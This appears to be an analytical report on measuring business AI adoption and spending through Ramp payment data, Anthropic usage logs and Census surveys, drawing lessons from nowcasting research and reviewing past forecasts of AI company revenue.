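The last two rows would greatly overstate growth in useful work for most companies. Elm, a hypothetical insurer, pays $10,000 a month for summaries of 50,000 claims. A year later, it could get summaries of the same quality for about $770, but it switches to a better model, still pays $10,000, and gets 50,000 summaries with somewhat fewer mistakes. Deflating Elm's spending by Epoch AI's figure would show a 13-fold increase in its use of AI, although it handles the same number of claims as before.

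The benchmark price applies to a buyer who wants last year's quality at the lowest possible cost. Many businesses buy newer models, and extra points on a test may be worth little to them. The price per token on Ramp fell by about half between the March peak and late October, while a 13-fold annual fall would have cut it by almost four-fifths. The benchmark measures price per test score, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if customers spent part of the saving on better models.

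Korinek and McKelvey's national estimates show how much adjusting for price can change measured growth. They put American spending on AI computing at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold rise. Adjusted for price, the output of AI models rose almost 39-fold. If all of that improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added about 4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound and acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic usefulness is uncertain. The 39-fold rise is a better measure of growth in what the models could do for buyers than of growth in what buyers got done.

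### More tokens for the same work

Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the price problem, but the number of tokens a task uses isn't fixed. The technology publisher O'Reilly notes that a single task can turn into dozens of calls to a model when an agent searches, uses tools and checks its own work.

Token use can also grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 tokens at each step, and rereads everything each time. It reads 190,000 tokens in ten steps and 580,000 in 20. An agent that takes 20 steps instead of ten to fix the same bug therefore reads about three times as many tokens.

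Some employers encouraged heavy use for its own sake, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens, according to Roytburg. Amazon and Meta had leaderboards of token use until May 2026. The language-learning company Duolingo backtracked on considering AI use in performance reviews, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). Employees ranked by token use have a reason to use more tokens whether or not their work needs them.

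Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and now limits what employees can spend, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026). Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with more value for customers. The software company ServiceNow also reportedly used up its full-year budget. In a KPMG survey of 204 American executives in May, only 26% said they could fully see what it cost to run AI.

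These cases are weaker evidence of waste than they may appear. A company that uses up its yearly budget in four months is spending at three times the planned rate, but the plan may have been too low. Average monthly token spending by businesses on Ramp rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, so a budget drawn up in 2025 could easily have been out of date before it took effect. Macdonald had difficulty finding a link, but there may still be one, since the benefits of better internal software may take a long time to reach customers.

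The cases show that spending can change for months without a matching change in useful output. Among Ramp's biggest spenders, AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four, and useful work is unlikely to jump as often. Similarly, if firms cut wasteful use in the summer of 2026, part of that summer's slowdown in spending involved no loss of output.

Spending can also change when a vendor switches between billing by employee and billing by usage, even if its customers' staff work exactly as before. A company that pays a fixed fee per employee can double its use at no extra cost, while one that pays by usage can't. In Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report*, products billed by usage made up 36% of spending on AI features inside ordinary business software, up from 24% a year earlier.

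### What usage logs add

A usage log records what customers did with a model, and it can cover free and flat-fee use that payments don't reflect. Anthropic publishes results from its own logs as the Anthropic Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition used a seven-day sample. Claude labels the conversations by answering set questions about anonymized transcripts, as Anthropic described in the January edition.

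One new label identifies the main output of each conversation. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Payment records can't be used to separate personal use from other use. However, the sample mixes private and business accounts, so it doesn't show how much personal use employers pay for.

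The index also shows that token counts are a poor measure of the number of jobs done. Among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. A firm whose staff go from asking for explanations to building apps could use 15 times as many tokens per conversation. Message counts are no better, since the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a single human prompt.

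Anthropic concludes that token use tends to rise with the value of the work. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and their typical tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A larger problem is that this comparison can't detect waste, because Anthropic measures a task's value by the wage of the occupation that usually does it. An agent that spends an hour on a programmer's task without making progress still counts as doing high-value work.

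The log is also limited to Claude, and it leaves out API traffic that reaches Claude through cloud providers, which may include traffic from many large companies. It counts conversations, so it can't be used to calculate the share of firms that have adopted AI. People in computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of use, compared with 4% of American employment. Transcripts also usually end before anyone decides whether to use the result.

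Ramp's token data are a second usage log. They cover several competing vendors and tie every token to a dollar amount, so spending can be separated into price and quantity. But they don't record the purpose of the work, so tokens used to write a useful report can't be distinguished from tokens used by a runaway agent. Ramp also warns that the data don't represent all AI spending on its platform.

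Neither log counts finished work, which is closer to what economists want to measure. Some vendors have begun to charge for it. Salesforce, a software company, charges a fixed rate per completed conversation with its AI agent, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Bontadini and colleagues suggest that such prices could give a price index a natural unit. The index would still have to adjust for how many tasks the AI agent completes without human help, because a conversation that ends with a call to a human agent is worth less than one that solves the customer's problem.

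## What nowcasting research says about fast private data

Economists were using fast private data to estimate official statistics well before anyone tracked AI spending. They worked with card payments, payroll records and internet searches, and could check how accurate their estimates were when the official figures came out.

### One equation and a correction

The simplest nowcast uses a single fast indicator:

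official growth = a + b × indicator growth + error

A forecaster estimates a and b by regression, which finds the line with the smallest squared errors over past periods for which both figures are known. Suppose that card spending and official retail sales grew like this over five months (the numbers are invented):

| Month | Card spending | Official retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
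| 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The best-fitting line has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. In the sixth month, card spending grows by 3.6%, and the official figure isn't out yet. The nowcast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.6, or 2.3%. Two weeks later, the statistical agency reports 2.0%. The forecaster adds the sixth month to the data and refits the line, which gives a = 0.52 and b = 0.47. If card spending grew by 3.6% again, the next nowcast would be 2.2%.

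A miss of 0.3 percentage points should be judged against the error of a forecast made without card data. A simple baseline is the average sales growth rate for the previous five months, 1.5%, which misses by 0.5 points. Researchers usually square the errors, average them over many periods, and divide the nowcast's result by the baseline's. For this one month, the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 0.36. A ratio below 1 means the nowcast was more accurate.

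### Series that end on different dates

Official and private series usually differ in frequency. GDP is quarterly, most economic indicators are monthly, and card data can be daily. The easiest way to combine two series is to average the more frequent one over each period of the other. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) lists more flexible methods, including mixed-data sampling, a regression that can give each week or month its own weight.

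The series also end on different dates, which forecasters call a jagged edge. On November 11, 2026, Ramp's adoption data ran to the end of October, the Census survey to October 18 (on its usual two-week schedule), and Anthropic's accounts to the end of September. Cutting every series back to the earliest end date would throw away the newest information.

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, developed a standard method for nowcasting American GDP. They used about 200 monthly series, which arrive in 35 releases each month. A regression with 200 coefficients would fit the past well but predict badly, so they first condensed the series into two common factors, weighted averages that capture most of the movement the series share. They then regressed GDP growth on the factors. If a series has no figure yet for the latest month, the method treats that figure as infinitely noisy,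 so it has no influence and the other series determine the factors.

They tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004, alongside a survey of professional forecasters. The baseline assumed constant growth:

| Quarter predicted | Model's squared error relative to baseline | Professional forecasters' |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two quarters ahead | 1.10 | 1.29 |
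| Three quarters ahead | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.18 | 1.36 |

For the current quarter, the model reduced the typical error by only about 5% (the square root of 0.91 is 0.95). For every later quarter, both the model and the professionals did worse than assuming constant growth. A good nowcast is therefore not evidence that the same data can predict next year.

A data release's timing mattered as much as its quality. A business survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia improved the nowcast a great deal because it came out during the month it described. Industrial production measures output directly, but it added almost nothing because earlier releases already contained the same information.

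A fair test uses only the data vintages that a forecaster would have had at the time. Giannone and colleagues could not get old vintages of every series, so they took data collected in March 2005 and hid whatever would not yet have been published on each date. They call this "pseudo" real time because the data still include later revisions. A test of Ramp's vendor shares would have the same problem if it used today's series, in which OpenAI's figure for April 2026 is about seven points higher than the one Ramp published that spring.

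### Card payments and retail sales

The Federal Reserve's spending index is the closest precedent for a payments-based measure of AI adoption. Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues built it from the records of First Data, which processed about $2 trillion of card payments a year (*From Transactions Data to Economic Statistics*, 2019). It was their third attempt in several years to turn private data into spending statistics.

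First Data's raw totals were useless for this purpose because they also changed when the company bought other payment processors and when merchants joined or left. Their growth rate swung wildly in 2014 while official retail sales grew steadily. For each month, the economists therefore kept only "constant merchants", those with sales in all of the 14 months ending in that month. Measuring growth over 12 months takes 13 months of data, and the extra month excludes merchants that joined partway through the first of those 13.

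Aladangady and colleagues also removed merchants with the wrong industry code, those that processed more than 40% of a month's sales on one day, and those with almost no sales in at least one month. For the window ending in January 2017, they kept 29% of merchants, which accounted for 51% of the dollars.

Each month has its own sample, so the samples must then be joined. Suppose the merchants in one sample sell $200 million a month on average, and those in the next sell $220 million over the same months. Multiplying the second sample's figures by 200 ÷ 220 removes the jump and leaves only the growth within each sample. The index for each day is the average of all the samples that cover it, up to 14.

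The last step is benchmarking, which corrects the mix of industries. Suppose restaurants and grocers each account for half of a panel's sales, but a census shows restaurants account for a quarter and grocers for three quarters. If restaurant sales grow by 8% and grocery sales by 2%, the panel's total grows by 5%. With the census shares, growth is 3.5% (0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 2%). The Fed economists set the level of each industry and region to match the 2012 Economic Census and used the card data for growth after that. Like weighting by firm size, benchmarking does not correct for differences within each group.

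The finished index was available three days after the end of a month, while the first official estimate took about two weeks. The index also helped to predict revisions. The first official estimates of three-month growth explained 48% of the variation in the final ones, and adding the card index raised this to 55%. Aladangady and colleagues describe the improvement as small overall, but say the index was particularly helpful when the first official estimate showed an unusually large change.

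A government shutdown delayed official retail spending data by a month in early 2019. The card index showed a modest fall in spending in December 2018, while the first official figure showed an exceptionally large one. By the time that figure came out, the card index for January was also available and pointed to a solid rebound, which the official data confirmed in March.

Daily data were more useful after hurricanes, whose effects are too short and local for a national monthly survey to capture. The index showed that Hurricane Irma reduced national retail spending by more than 7% the day after it reached Florida in 2017. Spending returned to normal within a week, but shoppers made up little of the lost spending.

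### What constant merchants leave out

A sample of constant merchants excludes new businesses and those that have closed. Aladangady and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the resulting error:

true growth ≈ constant-merchant growth + births − deaths

Births are the sales of new businesses, and deaths are the earlier sales of businesses that have closed, both as a share of the previous period's total. If continuing merchants' sales grow by 3%, births are 7% and deaths are 5%, true growth is about 5%, so the constant-merchant figure of 3% is about 2 points too low. If a recession cuts births to 3% and raises deaths to 8%, the constant-merchant figure becomes about 5 points too high. The error is therefore most likely to change at a turning point, when people most want fast data.

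A version of Ramp's index that tracked a constant set of customers would have the same weakness. Firm births would probably matter more than firm deaths, because new firms take up AI fastest.

### Later work with card data

In *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020) combined anonymized data from several private companies in a public database, the Opportunity Insights tracker, which reported weekly spending, business revenue, job postings and employment by county, sector and income group. Unlike a national total, the breakdown by income showed where the losses began. High-income people cut their spending sharply in March 2020, above all on services that require personal contact, and small businesses in affluent areas lost much of their revenue.

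Brinke, Fadejeva and colleagues (2023) tested accuracy more directly by adding card data held by Latvia's central bank to a nowcast of the country's retail trade during three waves of COVID-19. The model with card data was more accurate than every comparison model on months not used for fitting.

The Chicago Fed produces a weekly American index from eight indicators, including card payments, visits to shops and gasoline sales. Brave (2021), in *Blending Economic Statistics and Big Data*, reported that the index had predicted official retail sales roughly 50% more accurately than the consensus forecast since February 2020. Almost all of that period fell during the pandemic, so the gain may be smaller in normal times.

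The FRED Blog's *Early signals about retail sales* compares this index with official sales from April 2025 to March 2026, and the two lines look almost identical. The Chicago Fed adjusts its weekly figures to agree with the official ones once they are published, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. The method can be tested only with the estimates the Chicago Fed made before the official figures came out.

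Even a well-designed index needs upkeep. The Chicago Fed suspended the first version in early 2022 and later relaunched it. In July 2024 another agency discontinued the official price index that the Chicago Fed had used as a benchmark, so it had to switch to a related part of the consumer price index.

### Payroll data and jobs

The best evidence on combining private and official data comes from employment. ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covers about 26 million American workers, a fifth of private employment. Cajner, Crane and colleagues used ADP's records to build an employment index at the Federal Reserve, described in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* (2022).

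Their method resembles the one for card data. They measured growth only at businesses present in two consecutive weeks, then weighted the businesses to match the national mix of sizes and industries. Once a year they set the index to match a nearly complete count of jobs from unemployment insurance records, which arrives about two quarters late. The official monthly survey of employers uses the same benchmark, so the economists could see how far each source had been from the full count before its annual correction. Averaging their yearly figures gives:

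| Years | Average miss, ADP index | Average miss, official survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2010 | 212,000 jobs | 487,000 jobs |
| 2011 and 2012 | 496,000 jobs | 355,000 jobs |
| 2013 to 2017 | 612,000 jobs | 198,000 jobs |

The ADP index was much more accurate than the official survey during the Great Recession but much less accurate in the calm years that followed, when it overestimated job growth every year. By August 2008, the official survey showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs and the ADP index showed a loss of about 1 million. The final figure was 1.4 million. The official survey erred partly because its model for new and closing businesses carried forward the growth of earlier years and so overestimated new firms in the recession.

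The gain was modest for single months. A forecast that already used financial markets' expectations had a typical error of 84,000 jobs, and adding ADP data lowered it to 80,000. Cajner and colleagues point out that little further improvement was possible, because the official survey's sampling error is about 65,000. A forecast with a smaller error than that would be predicting the survey's random noise.

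They therefore also treated both sources as imperfect measures of true job growth. If the errors are independent, the best simple average gives ADP this weight:

weight on ADP = official error variance ÷ (official error variance + ADP error variance)

The two variances were nearly equal, so the weight was 0.49. A fuller model, which also used the months before and after, had a standard error of about 34,000 jobs, roughly half that of the official survey alone.

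Averaging Ramp's index with the Census rate would not bring a similar benefit. ADP and the official survey both estimate growth in the same quantity, so averaging them partly cancels their random errors. Ramp's 56.8% and the Census Bureau's 25.0% differ mainly because the two sources sample different firms and define adoption differently. An average of about 41% would not be an accurate adoption rate for either Ramp's customers or American firms as a whole.

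### When the benchmark or the supplier disappears

Fast data are most valuable in a sudden crisis. In an article for the IMF (2025), Claudia Sahm, one of the economists behind the card index, recalls that the Fed's weekly estimates from ADP data showed large job losses in late March 2020. The official employment report confirmed them more than a month later. Sahm still recommends using private data to complement official statistics, not replace them.

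The government shutdown of autumn 2025 left private sources as the only current evidence on jobs, and they disagreed. For September, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs while Revelio Labs, which uses online professional profiles, estimated a gain of 60,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. Without an official figure, nobody could tell which was closer. The Richmond Fed adds that many private estimates rely on official data for their weights, so a long interruption in official data would eventually make them less accurate.

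The Federal Reserve had also just lost its own supply of ADP data. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) reported that ADP stopped providing the data after Fed governor Christopher Waller mentioned them in a speech that August. The reason was unclear. ADP later began publishing weekly estimates for everyone (CPA Practice Advisor, *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*), but the Fed no longer had the detailed records behind its own index. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) concludes that private firms have conflicting goals and can't be relied on for consistent data over long periods. Ramp could likewise change or withdraw its AI index at any time.

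### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many visits to doctors were for flu-like illness, before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its count. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that in February 2013 the estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google had built the system to predict the CDC's reports, so a difference in definition can't excuse the error.

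Lazer and colleagues blame "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data instead of adding to it. They also blame continual changes in Google's search service and in how people used it. These changes meant that a link between searches and illness that held in one year could fail in the next.

Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's flu estimates with the CDC's slightly older figures, and recalibrating regularly, was substantially more accurate than using either source alone. Regular recalibration can largely correct a constant bias. Suppose the CDC's latest count, now two weeks old, was 4%, and Google's estimate for that week was 8%. If Google's estimate is now 9%, the forecaster can halve it to 4.5%.

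### A trial nowcast of AI adoption

Some published work is close to a nowcast of AI adoption but isn't one. The Census survey's question about the next six months produces a forecast. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large companies' use of AI from 1 to 5 based on their annual reports, but these yearly scores arrive later than the Census survey.

The figures that Ramp and the Census Bureau have published are enough for a rough trial. Each Census reading below covers two weeks that fall wholly or mostly in the month shown:

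| Month | Ramp | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 17.7% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 18.9% |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 19.8% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.7% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25.0% |

A regression on the first five rows estimates the Census rate as 0.1 plus 0.38 times Ramp's rate. For September, the equation predicts 21.4%, which is 3.3 points too low. Repeating the April reading would have been worse, with an error of 4.9 points. But the Bureau publishes every two weeks, so forecasters would have had newer figures than April's. Repeating July's reading of 21.7% would have been slightly more accurate than the equation.

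The equation failed because the relationship between the Census rate and Ramp's index changed. The Census rate rose by 0.43 points for each one-point rise in Ramp's index from November to April, and by 0.92 points from April to September.

A formula based on odds does better. In April the odds that a firm on Ramp paid for AI were about 4.1 times the odds that a firm in the Census survey used it. Keeping that ratio fixed gives 23.4% for September, an error of 1.3 points. The formula makes more sense than a straight line, which can go above 100%, but choosing it after seeing the result makes the test too easy.

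Correcting the nowcast with the latest official figure, as Lazer and colleagues recommend, helps much more. Ramp's rate rose by 0.9 points in October. Multiplying that by 0.38 and adding it to the Bureau's September reading of 24.7% gives 25.0%, exactly what the Bureau found. Assuming no change would have given an error of 0.3 points. The margin of error for the change between two simple random samples of 20,000 firms would be more than 0.8 points, so the success could easily be luck.

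### Which conditions AI adoption meets

Fast data on card spending and jobs helped most during large, sudden shocks. AI adoption has had no comparable shock. The Census adoption rate usually moves by a percentage point a month or less. Changes that small are hard to distinguish from sampling noise, and a forecaster loses little accuracy by repeating the last reading.

The current Census question also provides only 12 months of data up to October 2026, and AI was spreading throughout that period. Cajner and colleagues estimated their monthly regressions on 141 months of data, including a severe recession. Two rising series will fit a straight line well even if neither helps to predict the other, so the test is whether their monthly changes match, and 12 months is too few to establish that.

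Ramp's panel is less stable than the samples the Fed economists used because it has grown so quickly. A 14-month filter for October 2026 would keep only customers present since September 2025. That would be at most about six in ten current customers, though still a very large sample.

AI adoption is harder to benchmark than employment. Employers have to file unemployment insurance records, which give economists a nearly complete count of jobs they can use to correct both ADP's data and the official survey. Firms don't have to file anything comparable about their use of AI. The Census survey is the best available benchmark, but only about one firm in ten responds, and the adoption rate it reports is disputed.

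The 2025 shutdown would have been a natural time to nowcast the Census series, which stopped while Ramp's continued. But the survey resumed in November with a new question. A model fitted to the old question would have predicted a rate of 10% or 11%, while the Bureau reported 17.4%. The nowcast would have been wrong by more than 6 points even with perfect payment data.

Single readings for a sector are too noisy to serve as benchmarks. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites a Census rate of 45% for information firms in late March 2026, and the Bureau's figure for early May was 39.7%. That many information firms are unlikely to have stopped using AI in those weeks. A nowcast for the sector would need to average several readings before any correction.

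AI products also keep changing, as Google's search service did. If a software company adds AI to a package its customers already buy, some may cancel a separate AI subscription. Ramp's index would then fall even though use stayed the same or rose. A forecaster could detect this only by comparing the index with new survey results, and it would take months to distinguish a real gap from noise.

Ramp's data has little speed advantage in measuring AI adoption, because Census results arrive almost as quickly. For retail sales or GDP, fast data can arrive weeks or months before the official figure, which is the usual reason for a nowcast.

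AI companies' revenue is a more promising target. It can change sharply within a quarter, as it did in the summer of 2026, and accounts provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on a survey question. Payment data for a whole quarter can also be available weeks before the accounts. But the history is even shorter, since only seven quarters of Anthropic's revenue were public by November 2026. The baseline is also harder to beat, because Anthropic's own run rates gave a total within about 4% of its recognized revenue for the first nine months of the year. Payment data would be most useful in quarters when the company publishes no run rate. A forecaster would have to fit the model to total spending by a fixed set of customers and track the largest buyers separately.

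## How forecasts built on these data have fared

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI companies' revenue, and observers have several times seen a plateau in adoption that did not last. Both mistakes are partly due to the data, because a forecast usually starts from the latest published figure, which may be months old or due for revision.

### Revenue in 2025

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest (2025) asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, including the publicly reported combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median of 317 forecasts of the run rate was $16 billion. According to Epoch AI's review of the results, the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

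The respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 57.7% of the 111 valid ranges for revenue contained it. On the survey's other questions with ranges, the share was between 70% and 87%.

The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI run rate from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast therefore assumed 3.4-fold growth from a figure that was too low, while revenue grew 4.75-fold from the correct one. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, which splits into two nearly equal parts:

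1.9 = 1.36 (out-of-date starting figure) × 1.40 (growth too low)

With the right starting figure and the same growth, the median would have been about $22 billion.

Most respondents seem to have missed the significance of a figure in the survey's background notes, OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. If OpenAI's revenue doubled or tripled steadily over the year, that projection implied a year-end run rate of $16 billion to $19 billion for OpenAI alone, at least as much as the median forecast for all three companies combined.

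Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, predicted $17 billion. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls misreading the question as one about total revenue for the year. By coincidence, the forecast was close to that total, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $17.7 billion in 2025. But the misreading probably didn't cause the error, because Cotra got the forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure by an expected growth rate.

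Nine people answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2025) between February 9 and 17, 2025. Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and they gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion. The outcome was above that range, though they had given a 4.7% chance to a figure above $40 billion. Nine forecasters and one question are too few to judge the method. The similar miss in the much larger survey is better evidence that people who followed AI closely expected slower growth.

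### Revenue in 2026 and 2027

For December 2026, Cotra forecast a combined run rate of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $105 billion by August (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Even if OpenAI stayed at $40 billion, the two companies' combined run rate was already above $120 billion.

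The median will therefore probably be too low again, although the outcome should fall well inside Cotra's range. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Five times that figure would be about $150 billion.

A forecast that its publisher keeps updating shows how much each disclosure can matter. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) predicts Anthropic's run rate at the end of May 2027 and lists its past revisions:

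| Date of forecast in 2026 | Central forecast for May 2027 | News since the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | $93 billion | Launch and suspension of Fable 5 |
| August 6 | $115 billion | Various summer data |
| August 20 | $140 billion | Run rate of $65 billion |
| October 16 | $112 billion | Third-quarter revenue |
| October 26 | $115 billion | First public filing |
| November 14 | $128 billion | Amended filings and a new model |

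The central forecast rose by half in two months, fell by a fifth in the next two, and then rose again. All six values fall within FutureSearch's November 80% range of $92 billion to $188 billion, so the range is a better guide than any of the central figures.

Such swings are hard to avoid when growth is this uneven. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, according to FutureSearch's question page for the same forecast. It had therefore grown by about 4.5% a month in August and September, then by 14% in October alone, to $81 billion. Seven more months of growth would bring it to about $110 billion at the slower rate and about $204 billion at the faster one.

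### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate to the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic separately and extended both lines until they met. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the crossing date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

The time until two such lines cross depends on the gap between the companies and on the ratio of their growth rates:

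years to crossing = ln(OpenAI's run rate ÷ Anthropic's) ÷ ln(Anthropic's yearly growth ÷ OpenAI's)

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. If they grew 3.4-fold and tenfold a year respectively, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI after 0.74 years, in late September 2026. That is slightly later than Epoch AI's date, because Epoch AI's fitted lines don't pass exactly through the year-end figures. If Anthropic grew only sevenfold a year, it would overtake OpenAI more than four months later.

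Anthropic's reported run rate rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion on April 6. OpenAI's was $25 billion at the end of February and had apparently only just passed $30 billion by the end of May, according to Evans (2026). Interpolating between these figures suggests that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in late March, at about $26 billion, five months before the central date in Epoch AI's forecast but inside its interval.

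The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, but adjusting for this moves the date when Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's by less than a month. Adding $8 billion, the upper estimate for OpenAI's uncounted partner sales, to its run rate puts the crossing in the second half of April. The shift is small because Anthropic was growing so fast.

Epoch AI was wrong about both growth rates, and both errors made the date it forecast too late. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in about three months, while OpenAI's grew at a pace of roughly 2.7-fold a year between December and May. An FT story relayed by Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's start to the year as sluggish.

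Epoch AI also tried a version in which Anthropic's growth slowed after July 2025 to sevenfold a year. This version fitted the past data moderately better, but its forecast was less accurate because it put the crossing in December 2026. Epoch AI had warned that its intervals reflected only noise in the data and were not complete forecasts. The companies themselves were reportedly budgeting for even slower growth in 2026, about 2.2-fold at OpenAI and fourfold or less at Anthropic.

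### The plateaus of 2025

In June 2025, when Ramp's index stood at 41% for May, *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) linked the pause in adoption to possible frustration among businesses that had seen no return on AI. A month later, The Information reported that the index appeared to have fallen from 42.5% to 42%, its first decline since the start of 2023. Adoption then rose to 43.3% in July.

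The revisions to the May figure were larger than the June decline. Ramp first published the figure as 41% and raised it to 42.5% a month later. After another update to Ramp's model, it was about 41.4%, and the decline had almost disappeared. Nobody could have told from these data in June or July 2025 whether adoption had stopped growing.

Spending also moved differently from adoption. More companies were canceling chatbot subscriptions, but payments for using models through APIs kept rising, according to The Information. A forecaster predicting revenue would have done better to ignore the adoption rate that summer.

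A drop in large firms' AI use in the Census Bureau's survey added to the worry. *Is the AI bubble about to burst?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the six-week average for firms with more than 250 employees had fallen from 13.5% to about 12%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought this was probably a bad sign for companies whose valuations depend on widespread AI use. Kahn said the drop might be temporary, because the share of firms planning to use AI had not fallen.

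Chance could easily explain the drop among large firms. They supply about 2% of the roughly 20,000 responses in each round, so a six-week average of three rounds includes about 1,300 large-firm responses. For simple random samples of that size, the margin of error for the change between two separate averages is about 2.6 percentage points, well above the observed fall of 1.5 points.

The overall Census rate also fell, from 9.3% to 8.4% in July, as Kharazian noted. This fall is harder to dismiss as sampling error, because the margin of error for such a change is only about 0.6 points with simple random samples. But the rate recovered, averaging about 10% over the last four readings under the old question. For large firms, the old series can't be followed past November, when the question changed.

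Ramp's index fell again in September 2025, by 0.7 points to 43.8%. This decline was broader, with adoption flat or falling in every industry except technology and restaurants. Ramp suggested the decline might be temporary because customers were staying longer. Barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 still subscribed at the end of that year, compared with more than 80% in 2024.

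Adoption was flat again in November, at 45%. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Kharazian declined to say the boom was over. Growth could resume if models improved, or if early adopters found the best uses for AI and other firms copied them. Kharazian thought both were likely, especially the second.

Growth did resume, and the index reached 50.4% in March 2026 and 56.8% in October. Better models seem to have mattered more than Kharazian expected, at least for revenue. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The adoption data alone can't show whether firms that started using AI did so because of the same improvement or because they were copying other firms.

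### How one flat quarter lowers the estimated ceiling

A pause matters most to forecasters who fit an S-shaped curve, because the curve treats slower growth as a sign that the ceiling is near. Three evenly spaced readings, a, b and c, are enough to determine a logistic curve. Its ceiling K is:

K = b × (ab + bc − 2ac) ÷ (b² − ac)

Suppose the share of firms using AI in a country is 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% in five successive quarters. The first, third and fifth readings give a ceiling of 40 × (1,200 + 2,000 − 3,000) ÷ (1,600 − 1,500), or 80%.

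Now suppose the fifth reading is 45% because adoption paused for one quarter. The same formula gives a ceiling of 48%, so the forecaster expects only three more points of growth instead of 30.

Small errors in measurement also have large effects:

| Fifth reading | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 45% | 48% |
| 49% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 51% | 103% |

If the last reading were one point higher or lower, the ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to an impossible 103%. A curve fitted to all five readings would be somewhat steadier.

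If growth resumes after the pause, with readings of 50% and 55% in the next two quarters, the ceiling estimated from the first, fourth and seventh readings is 63%. So the pause still lowers the estimate six months after it ends.

Ramp's figures show the same problem. The index was about 41.4% in May 2025, 44.5% in August and 45.0% in November. A forecaster who put those three readings into the formula in December would have found a ceiling of 45.1%, and adoption passed that level the same month.

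### Ramp's own projection

In the autumn of 2025, Ramp projected that the average AI contract would reach $1 million in 2026. It called this its first-ever projection. The average had grown from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 so far in 2025, or 3.7-fold a year, and Ramp expected growth to slow to 1.9-fold.

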